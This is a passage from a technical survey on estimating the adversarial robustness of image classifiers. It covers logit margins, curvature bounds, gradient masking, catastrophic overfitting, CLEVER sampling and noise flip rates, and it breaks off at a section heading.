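Ngnawé and colleagues suggest an explanation. Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which gives each class i a weight vector w_i and computes the logits from the features. In the space of features, the boundary between two classes is flat, and its distance is exactly

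(z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖\*

If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the divisor is constant, and the logit margin is proportional to the distance in feature space. Using the exact feature distance instead of the logit margin made little difference in the reported tests.

The remaining step is to relate distances between features to distances between pixels. If h locally preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions towards the boundary, and this factor is the same for all inputs, then the input margin is proportional to the feature distance and therefore to the logit margin. The slope in the first-order estimate is then the same at every input, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. A classifier that stretches distances around B ten times as much as around A gives the wrong order, even if the factor is constant near each.

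As evidence, they measured how far the features move when an image changes into its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, as the explanation predicts.

With only an upper limit on the slope, a large logit margin proves that an input is stable, but a small one does not prove that it is fragile. If no slope exceeds 40, B's logit margin of 8 guarantees an input margin of at least 0.2, while A's logit margin of 2 guarantees only 0.05, even though A's true input margin is 0.5.

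### Measurements on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, all trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. For each network, they ran FAB on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the distance and used the length of the change it found as the input margin. They counted an image as fragile if this margin was at most 8/255.

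FAB gives only upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so its estimates were checked against AutoAttack. For each network, the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 was compared with the accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The distances are therefore about right as a group at that radius, but the check doesn't show whether individual images are ranked correctly by distance.

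The Kendall correlation measures margin consistency. It is the share of pairs of images that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen stable one. The last column of the table gives the share of stable images that a threshold flags when it catches 95% of the fragile ones. The first row leaves out two networks that did much worse.

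| Images and radius | Networks | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Stable images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 96–99% | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 91–96% | 25–36% |

These are strong results for a score that needs no computation beyond the prediction. But none of the networks is perfectly margin-consistent, and catching nearly all the fragile images means flagging between a sixteenth and a third of the stable ones. The ImageNet results are also less certain because they come from only 1,000 images.

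Ngnawé and colleagues also varied the radius for one CIFAR-10 network and one CIFAR-100 network, and the AUROC stayed high. The test is not very informative at radii below 2/255 or above 16/255, because almost all the images fall into one group.

The logit margin threshold that caught 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 network to 11.0 for another, so each network needs its own threshold. A suitable threshold can also replace most of the attacks in a robustness test. After attacking 500 images to set the threshold, Ngnawé and colleagues could estimate a network's accuracy under attack on all 10,000 images fairly well, except for the two networks missing from the table.

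### Two exceptions and the pseudo-margin

The logit margin was a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary on two networks, one by Ding and colleagues (Kendall correlation 0.28) and one by Xu and colleagues (0.43). A correlation of 0.28 means that the logit margin and the distance rank more than a third of all pairs of inputs in opposite orders.

Both exceptions come from training methods that try to enlarge input margins directly, which may explain them. Such a method can push the boundary away from an image without a matching increase in its logit margin. This is only a guess from two networks, and an l2 network trained with Ding and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.66. Lack of robustness doesn't explain the exceptions, because the network by Xu and colleagues classified 63.9% of images correctly under attack, more than most of the others, while a CIFAR-100 network with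 only 19% had a correlation of 0.83.

For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the features. They used 5,000 training images, with FAB distances as the targets, and called the output a pseudo-margin.

| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Stable images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
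| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The features of both networks therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin misses. The pseudo-margin needs no class labels, but it needs thousands of attacks in advance and ranks images less accurately than the logit margin on most of the other networks. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test the margin divided by the slope. That test would have shown whether uneven slopes caused the problem and whether a few backward passes could fix it.

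Training for too long might also destroy margin consistency. When training continues well past the point of zero errors, the features of each class gather around a single point (neural collapse). If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks don't collapse completely, but they did not measure how much less closely the ranking of images by margin matches their ranking by distance as the features converge.

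The score is also untested against an adversary who knows about it. The adversarial examples that FAB found had very small logit margins, well below the detection thresholds, so the score would flag them too, but it might not flag examples further past the boundary.

### Why ordinary networks are different

All of these networks were adversarially trained. Without that training, almost every image is fragile at a radius of 8/255, so a score has few robust images to separate from the fragile ones. For two CIFAR-10 networks trained in the ordinary way, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average l-infinity distances to the boundary of 0.008 and 0.015 times the largest pixel value, or about one quarter and one half of 8/255.

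A smaller radius would not help much, because in Yan and Weng's results the median input margin for an ordinary network's correct predictions is less than a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. A detector with a radius that small would separate images by their response to changes that such an image can't record.

The logit margin also probably would not rank the images of an ordinary network correctly, since ordinary training does not encourage similar slopes. Han and colleagues found that softmax confidence estimated stability under noise poorly, while estimates that used both margin and slope were accurate when the noise was weak. The linear formulas stayed accurate at higher noise levels in networks trained to have small gradients. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary varied less between directions in an adversarially trained network than in an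 ordinary one. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes the boundary more regular, but the finding compares directions around one image, not different images.

### Extensions since 2025

Several newer studies use the logit margin or its ratio to a slope, but they don't repeat the comparison with attack distances. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* uses small logit margins to identify unreliable slides and give them more weight in training. It reports Kendall correlations between the logit margin and the distance in feature space of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Both quantities come from the same logits, so a high correlation between them is not evidence of how far the pixels must change to cross the decision boundary.

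*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) applies the ratio to a classifier that first rates a bird on 312 attributes, such as the shape of its beak, and then names the species with a linear layer. The score is the reciprocal of the distance to the boundary in attribute space. The paper reports that a new training method increased this distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 while changing accuracy by no more than 2.2%. A true distance can't be that large, because each attribute lies between 0 and 1, so no two points are more than √312, or 17.7, apart. If the classifier still distinguishes between species, there must be a boundary within 17.7 of every bird. The reported number may come from the method's use of a pseudo-inverse, which can produce huge values when the weight vectors of different species are nearly the same.

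*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides the margin by the classifier's sensitivity to changes in meaning rather than in pixels, and uses the distribution of this ratio to bound the share of inputs that an adversary could flip. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) looks for inputs that an adversary has already attacked. If the slope is limited, a small change can't move an image far past the boundary, so a successful attack leaves a small logit margin.

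*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares margin and sensitivity under mild perturbations rather than adversarial ones. In 84 runs with convolutional networks and transformers, the images whose predicted class changed were mostly those with small margins. How far the logits moved was almost unrelated to the margin in the convolutional networks, but using both improved the detection of wrong predictions by only 0.003 in AUROC over the margin alone. The slope may still matter for fragility, because an adversary follows the steepest direction, which mild perturbations rarely test.

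## Why a small slope can sit next to a failure

If the slope changes between the input and the decision boundary, the first-order estimate of the input margin can be wrong by any factor. Even a function with a one-line formula can make the estimate twenty times the true margin.

Let m(r) be the logit margin that remains after an adversary has moved an input a distance r in the worst direction, and suppose that

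m(r) = 1 − 0.1r − 2/(1 + exp(−40(r − 0.5)))

The last term is a smooth step that stays close to 0 until r nears 0.5 and then climbs quickly to 2. At the input, the margin is 1 and the slope is 0.1, so the first-order estimate of the input margin is 10, but the class changes at r = 0.4975.

| Distance r | Margin predicted from the slope | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| 0.40 | 0.960 | 0.924 |
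| 0.45 | 0.955 | 0.717 |
| 0.50 | 0.950 | −0.050 |
| 0.60 | 0.940 | −1.024 |

The step changes the slope at the input by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷, so no local sensitivity score can detect the step, whether the score uses the gradient length, the input Fisher matrix or the margin divided by the slope. Measuring the second derivative at the input would not help either, because the step changes it by less than 10⁻⁵.

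### How far a slope can be trusted

The missing knowledge is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose that it changes by at most H per unit of distance anywhere near the input. If the slope starts at g, it is at most g + Hs at distance s. Adding up these slopes from 0 to r gives a loss of margin of at most gr + Hr²/2. The class can't change while this is less than the logit margin m, so it can't change at any distance shorter than

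r = [−g + √(g² + 2Hm)] / H

When H = 0, the formula reduces to m/g, the first-order estimate. The table gives the guaranteed radius for a margin of 1 and two slopes.

| H | Radius if g = 0.1 | Radius if g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 8.3 | 18 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.140 | 0.141 |

In the last row, making the slope ten times smaller adds less than 1% to the radius. When H is large, the guaranteed radius is roughly √(2m/H), so the slope hardly matters.

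For the smooth step, H is about 308 and the guaranteed radius is 0.08, which is correct but only a sixth of the true distance. The radius is this small because the formula covers the worst case, in which the margin bends downwards as fast as H permits from the start. The 10% trimmed mean has a similar problem, since its maximum-bias curve stays near the tangent almost until the estimate breaks down. In both cases, the slope is a reliable predictor only over the range where the curvature is bounded.

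Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the formula for any number of classes and any lp norm. One computes the radius for each rival class, with the dual norm of the gradient of the logit gap as g, and takes the smallest. They also prove a limit in the other direction. If g² is at least 2Hm, the class must change by the time an adversary reaches

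r = [g − √(g² − 2Hm)] / H

With a margin of 1, a slope of 0.1 and H = 0.004, the boundary lies between 8.5 and 13.8. Once H exceeds 0.005, the distance to the boundary has no upper limit, because the margin may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. So the slope can be used to prove that an input is fragile as well as stable, but only where the classifier is very nearly linear.

Finding H for a real network is difficult. Entesari and colleagues combine limits for the separate layers, which requires a network without sudden changes of slope. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits while keeping such a limit low. They could prove that 69.79% of predictions were correct and stable with two layers, but only 53.19% with four. With an older method of proof, the figure was about 45% at either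 depth.

One shortcut is to set H to the curvature measured at the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) derive the same formula this way in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, assuming that the loss is quadratic around the input. For the smooth step, the shortcut gives 10 again.

### Gradient masking

A real network's design or training can make it resemble the example. Gradient masking is the general term for when a model's gradients are uninformative even though adversarial changes exist nearby. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, credits the first definition to Papernot and colleagues, who in 2017 studied attacks made without access to a model's gradients.

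Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish masking that a network learns from masking that a defence creates by design. They found that seven defences from a single 2018 conference relied on the second kind, and they describe three ways in which it arises:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some part of the computation has no usable derivative.
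- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomises the network or the input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as passing an image through a network many times.

Rounding the input is an easy way to shatter a gradient. Suppose the two-pixel classifier of cats and dogs first rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Small changes to the image (0.60, 0.40) then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the first-order estimate of the distance is infinite. But lowering x₁ by slightly more than 0.05 makes it round to 0.5, which changes the prediction to dog.

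Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers whose gradients were exactly zero after ordinary training. Softmax saturation and limited numerical precision together caused this, and a different loss function fixed it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. For one of them, replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack's success, so the gradient contained almost no useful information. Goodfellow raised masking as an objection to CLEVER, a score based on gradients sampled around an input.

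### Catastrophic overfitting

The best-studied form of learned masking comes from an attempt to save computation in adversarial training, which normally runs a multi-step attack such as PGD on every batch of images. A faster version uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step that shifts every pixel value by the full radius in the direction of the gradient's sign. This step is the best possible attack if the loss is linear within the radius, so FGSM and the first-order distance estimate rely on the same assumption.

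Networks can learn to violate that assumption. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the radius, fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at an image had become almost unrelated to the gradients around it.

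Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights frequently during the collapse and found that it took only 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% as robustness disappeared. A three-step attack was no better than FGSM at detecting the damage, because accuracy under it rose to 86%. Logit margins measured before the collapse gave some warning, since images with small margins tended to fail first.

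An overfitted network may classify an image correctly after a large step but misclassify it after a smaller one. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues trained a network at a fixed radius of 8/255, then varied the size of the FGSM step. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. The network had learned to classify the points that the training attack reached, but not the region between those points and the image. Of the networks described here, this one is closest in shape to the smooth step.

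The collapse has no agreed explanation. Pan shows that the weights can move from robust to collapsed while the training loss stays within 7.5% of its level, so the loss does little to prevent the move. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a particular trigger pattern, here the training attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets features that several classes share. All three accounts could be true, since they concern the weights, the attack and the features respectively.

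### Kinks in piecewise-linear networks

Many image networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. The logits are then linear functions joined at kinks, where units switch on or off. One can build the counterexample with a single such unit:

m(r) = 1 − 0.1r − 20 max(0, r − 0.45)

The class again changes at 0.4975. At the input, the derivatives of every order now equal those of a straight line that reaches zero at 10. The slope jumps from 0.1 to 20.1 at the kink, so no finite H exists and the curvature formula doesn't apply.

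Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this mechanism in an overfitted network with one layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights slid across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified noise. On an untouched image, most of its units were off and contributed nothing to the gradient, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

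### Measuring gradient masking

Gomes tested five measures on about two dozen CIFAR-10 networks. The two that worked best were the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find, and the average cosine between successive PGD perturbations. The table shows the first measure for several networks, along with the length of the loss gradient. All the figures are for test images, and the attacks use a radius of 8/255.

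| Network | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Gradient length | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 0% | 0.068 | 0.06 |
| FGSM training, overfitted | 73% | 0% | 0.397 | 0.07 |
| FGSM training, not overfitted | 33.5% | 26% | 0.024 | 0.70 |
| PGD training | 35% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76% | 39% | 0.022 | 0.45 |

The overfitted network has the longest gradients in the table, about twenty times as long as those of the PGD-trained network. A score based on gradient length would have flagged it, so it is not a pure example of a small slope next to a failure. The ordinary network on its own training images is a better example. Its average gradient there was less than a fifth as long as that of the FGSM-trained network that had not overfitted, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0% and the FGSM-trained network's only to 62.5%.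 Softmax saturation probably explains much of this, since these are gradients of the loss.

Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, shows that gradient length can fail to reveal masking. Its gradients are about as long as those of the PGD-trained network, but nearly half of the images that withstand FGSM fail under AutoAttack. Its lower cosine gives some warning. A low cosine means only that the gradient at the image is a poor guide over the whole radius. It does not prove masking, because the ordinary network scores as low as the overfitted one, and PGD defeats the ordinary network every time.

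Some checks for gradient masking use steps that are too short to be useful. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, compares gradients with the actual change in loss over l2 steps of 0.0001 to 0.01, and takes their close agreement as evidence against masking. The smooth step would easily pass this check. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 moves the image an l2 distance of about 6, roughly 600 times the longest step tested.

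*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, makes its checks at the attack radius instead. PGD must do better than a random perturbation and at least as well as an attack that uses no gradients, and an attack with a huge radius must succeed. All 50 evaluated cases passed, though each was checked on only one example. A fourth check, that the reported loss never falls as the radius grows, always passes because the value reported for each radius includes the best perturbations from smaller radii.

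Passing a list of checks does not prove that a network is free of gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the five usual warning signs do not cover every form of masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that handles deterministic, randomised and multimodal systems alike. Pan reports that one collapsed network still did well against PGD attacks on the validation images, and knows of no statistic from those images that would have revealed the collapse.

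The problem is easier to detect during training. Teymourian and colleagues compare two gradients that fast adversarial training already computes, one before the attack step and one after it. In their example, the cosine between these gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

### Training for low curvature

If curvature makes a slope misleading, one remedy is to penalise curvature during training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further train an ordinary network with a penalty on the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away. They use a finite step because the exact second derivative of a ReLU network's logits is zero. Their method, CURE, needs two backward passes per update, compared with roughly ten for strong adversarial training.

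*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure that also works for kinks. For each image, the method searches for the point within the radius where the loss differs most from its tangent, and penalises that difference, γ. The same measure applied to the logit gap also guarantees that the class can't change within radius r if gr + γ is less than m. For the smooth step, gr + γ is 0.08 at a radius of 0.4 and 1.05 at a radius of 0.5, so this guarantee would be nearly exact. But finding γ means searching the whole neighbourhood. Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD to measure it, which takes as much computation as a strong attack, and a search that misses the worst point underestimates γ.

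Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment directly. The table compares all three methods with multi-step adversarial training. The attacks and networks differ between rows, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable.

| Method | Data and radius | Accuracy under attack | Multi-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
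| Local linearity (γ) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Local linearity (γ) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.9% | 33.2% |

Without a penalty, the ordinary network in the CURE comparison and the FGSM-trained networks in the GradAlign comparison had about 0% accuracy under attack. Low curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though perhaps not all of it. The local linearity penalty reduced training time on ImageNet from 36 hours to 7, while GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower. At 16/255 on ImageNet, the local linearity penalty lost its advantage, with 6.1% accuracy under attack compared with 6.3% for adversarial training.

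Newer methods have overtaken GradAlign on CIFAR-10. In Pan's comparison under AutoAttack at 8/255, GradAlign reaches 48.0% accuracy, and Pan's own method is the best of the fast methods at 50.5%. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on the validation images drops by more than eight percentage points. ELLE, a penalty on local non-linearity that is more recent than GradAlign, averages 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, so it does not reliably prevent collapse.

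Fast methods that do well on CIFAR-10 can also fail on other images. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack for two earlier methods of this kind. Their own method, which takes smaller attack steps in training when the curvature is high, reached 35.5%. Anyone applying a slope-based score to a new kind of image should therefore check the network's curvature on those images.

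### When the slope is informative

Defenders of local scores can reply that many robust networks have little curvature over the radius that matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 before and after adversarial fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so after fine-tuning that gradient was enough to find most of the failures that 20-step PGD found.

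Gomes measured linearity more directly, by using the gradient to predict the logit of the predicted class after a perturbation. For perturbations of size 8/255, the average relative error ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 for nine published defences that showed no sign of masking, and from 3.9 to 5.4 for three ordinary networks. This fits Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that the logit margin ranks images well in most adversarially trained networks.

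These results are averages, but a fragility score has to be right about individual images. Computing a second gradient some distance from the input would catch many of the exceptions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that after adversarial fine-tuning, the direction of greatest curvature nearly coincided with the gradient (average cosine 0.90), so a step along the gradient is a good place to look. But one extra point can miss a narrow failure. At a distance of 1, the smooth step's slope is 0.1 again, and only the changed class shows that the point is past the step. In Teymourian and colleagues' overfitted network, even the class would often be right again at 6/255 after being wrong at 2/255.

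Near-linearity at one radius may not extend to a larger one. When Gomes doubled the radius from 8/255 to 16/255, the error of the linear prediction more than doubled for seven of the nine published defences. Ranking images by slope may therefore work much less well at 16/255, even if it works well at 8/255.

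## Scores that test a whole neighbourhood of the input

Evaluating the classifier at many points around an image can reveal failures that derivatives at the image miss. So can increasing a corruption until the prediction changes, which gives a score more like a breakdown point than a slope. These scores differ greatly in how much computation they need, and only some come with a proven guarantee.

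### CLEVER and the steepest slope nearby

Dividing the logit margin m by L, the steepest slope of the logit gap around the image, gives a guaranteed distance. L, also called the local Lipschitz constant, is too hard to compute exactly, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it from random samples. They called the resulting score CLEVER. For each rival class, one computes it as follows:

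1. Pick random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image, in 500 batches of 1,024.
2. Compute the dual norm of the gradient of the logit gap at each point, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 largest values and use its upper end as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the logit margin by this estimate. If the result exceeds 5, use 5.

The score for the image is the smallest result over all the rival classes.

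The distribution is needed because the steepest slope in a sample is usually less than L and never more, so dividing by it would make the image look too safe. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches can converge to only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, which the slopes must also have if L is finite. The fit passed a statistical test for nearly every image, but it describes only the slopes that the samples reached.

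CLEVER doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it is slow. It needs 512,000 gradients per rival class, while Weng and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 iterations. The table compares the average CLEVER score with the average l2 distance at which CW changed the predicted class.

| CIFAR-10 network | CW distance | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.253 | 0.219 |
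| Convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Convolutional, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Convolutional, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The scores were lower than the attack distances, as they should be, and ranked the networks in nearly the same order. The agreement was worse on handwritten digits, where the plain convolutional network had the lowest average score of the four, although CW needed the second-largest changes to fool it.

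A true lower bound cannot exceed the distance of a successful attack. On ImageNet, CLEVER exceeded the l2 distance found by the CW attack for at most 4% of images on two networks, but for 15–25% on a third, Inception-v3. CLEVER did worse on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network when CW targeted the most likely wrong class. The attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262, while the average score for that class was 0.599.

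### Where the random points land

A ball in thousands of dimensions has nearly all its volume close to its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 5, only about two of the 512,000 points would lie within 4.98 of the image. Yet each point moves very little along any fixed direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.09, because its total displacement is spread over 3,072 dimensions.

This is a problem if the classifier has a kink in one direction. Suppose the logit margin follows the kinked example from the previous section along one direction and doesn't change along any other. The margin starts at 1, the slope jumps from 0.1 to 20.1 at a distance of 0.45, and the class changes at 0.4975. A random point has about a 3 in 10 million chance of getting past the kink, so the chance that at least one of the 512,000 points does is only 14%. If none does, every slope in the sample is 0.1,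 the ratio is 10, and the score is 5, about ten times the true distance. If one does, the estimate of L is at least 20.1 and the score is at most 0.05, about a tenth of the true distance. A smaller ball makes an overestimate more likely, because its points move even less along the kinked direction.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network that rounds each pixel value to one of about 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero everywhere except at the jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER gives the image a very high robustness score, as if the classifier were constant.

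CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite L, which rules out jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples still miss them. The ramps are also so steep that even the exact value of L would be of little use, because the guaranteed distance would be close to zero.

Goodfellow's broader complaint was that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Rounding errors can also set gradients to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Someone who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

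Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an image. A designer can apply the rounding when running the network but compute the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two input transformations that mask gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The correction worked, since masking would have raised the scores.

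They also argued that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using logits, and that sampling many points around the image probably avoids masking confined to a small region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's overfitted network supports the second point, since slight random noise switched on the units that made it fragile. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of silent failure, because although a designer can bypass a known rounding step, the kinked classifier doesn't have one.

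The same paper introduced a second-order CLEVER, which samples curvatures instead of slopes. It uses the previous section's formula for a guaranteed radius, with the largest curvature in the ball as H. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. On average, both scores were lower than the perturbation size at which the CW attack succeeded. For the least likely class, they were 0.051 and 0.057, while CW succeeded at 0.310.

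### Quad-CLEVER and the effort of an attack

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, dropped the sampling altogether. They study attacks that make an object detector overlook a pedestrian, and they want to know in advance which images will take the most work. Their score, Quad-CLEVER, uses the slope b at the image and the curvature κ in the steepest direction. It treats the margin along that direction as m − br + κr²/2 and solves for the distance r at which it reaches zero:

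r = 2m / (b + √(b² − 2κm))

Computing r for each pedestrian takes one gradient and one further derivative calculation, and the image's score is the smallest r. Despite its name, Quad-CLEVER is a local sensitivity score, and Xu and colleagues do not present it as a guaranteed radius.

Including the curvature can make the estimate much more accurate. In the two-pixel classifier with the extra term added to the dog logit, the l2 input margin is 0.028. The first-order estimate is 0.040, and Quad-CLEVER gives 0.029. With the term subtracted, the number under the square root in Quad-CLEVER is negative, because a straight line in the steepest direction never reaches the boundary. For the kinked classifier, the curvature at the image is zero, so Quad-CLEVER gives 10, the same as the first-order estimate.

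Xu and colleagues ranked street scenes by Quad-CLEVER and by the number of steps an attack needed. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly for PGD on one collection of images and very closely on another, and moderately for TOG, an attack designed for object detectors. Each PGD step had the same length, so the number of steps roughly measures how far the attack had to go, which makes the PGD result relevant to input margins. However, the result comes from one detector architecture, and masked gradients would both slow PGD and raise the score.

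An attacker can also use the score to save computation by spending fewer steps on easy images and more on hard ones. This made PGD noticeably more efficient on the first collection but only slightly more efficient on the second.

### Counting noisy copies that change class

A simpler test needs no gradients. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The flip rate is the share of copies whose class differs from the original prediction. Han and colleagues use the term average-case robustness for the share that keep the original class.

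The flip rate distinguishes between images that are equally easy for an adversary to attack. Han and colleagues describe two images that each have an adversarial example within the permitted radius. If another class occupies 1% of the region around the first image and 99% of the region around the second, random changes will rarely cause an error for the first but nearly always will for the second. An input margin does not measure this difference.

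For some boundaries, the flip rate also gives the input margin. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this component is normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The class changes when the component exceeds d, so

flip rate = 1 − Φ(d/σ), and therefore d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − flip rate)

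With σ = 0.1 and a flip rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise over 3,072 pixel values is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. An adversary can therefore change the class with a perturbation about 1/24 as long as noise that leaves the class unchanged 99% of the time.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the same example and compares the formula with real networks. For most test images, adversarial examples were about as close as the formula predicted from the errors in noise.

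The formula requires a flat boundary but not a constant slope, so it is useful where gradients fail. The kinked classifier has a flat boundary at 0.4975. With σ = 0.2, about 64 of 10,000 noisy copies would change class, and the formula would give a distance between roughly 0.49 and 0.51, allowing for one standard error of sampling. CLEVER's estimate for the same image was either 5 or less than 0.05.

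But the flip rate depends on the whole shape of the boundary, and boundaries with different shapes can have the same nearest point to the image. The table compares three made-up boundaries, each 0.233 from the image, at σ = 0.1.

| The class changes when the displacement exceeds | Flip rate | Distance from the formula | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 in one direction | 1% | 0.233 | 0.233 |
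| 0.233 in any of 50 perpendicular directions | 39.5% | 0.027 | 0.233 |
| 0.074 in all of ten perpendicular directions | 0.00004% | 0.49 | 0.233 |

In the second row, the image has decision boundaries on all sides, so there are many that noise could cross. Paiton and colleagues found that real images often have close boundaries in dozens of directions, so this error is plausible in practice, though it is on the side of caution. The third row is the dangerous case because the other class occupies a narrow corner that an adversary can aim for but noise almost never enters.

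### How many copies are enough?

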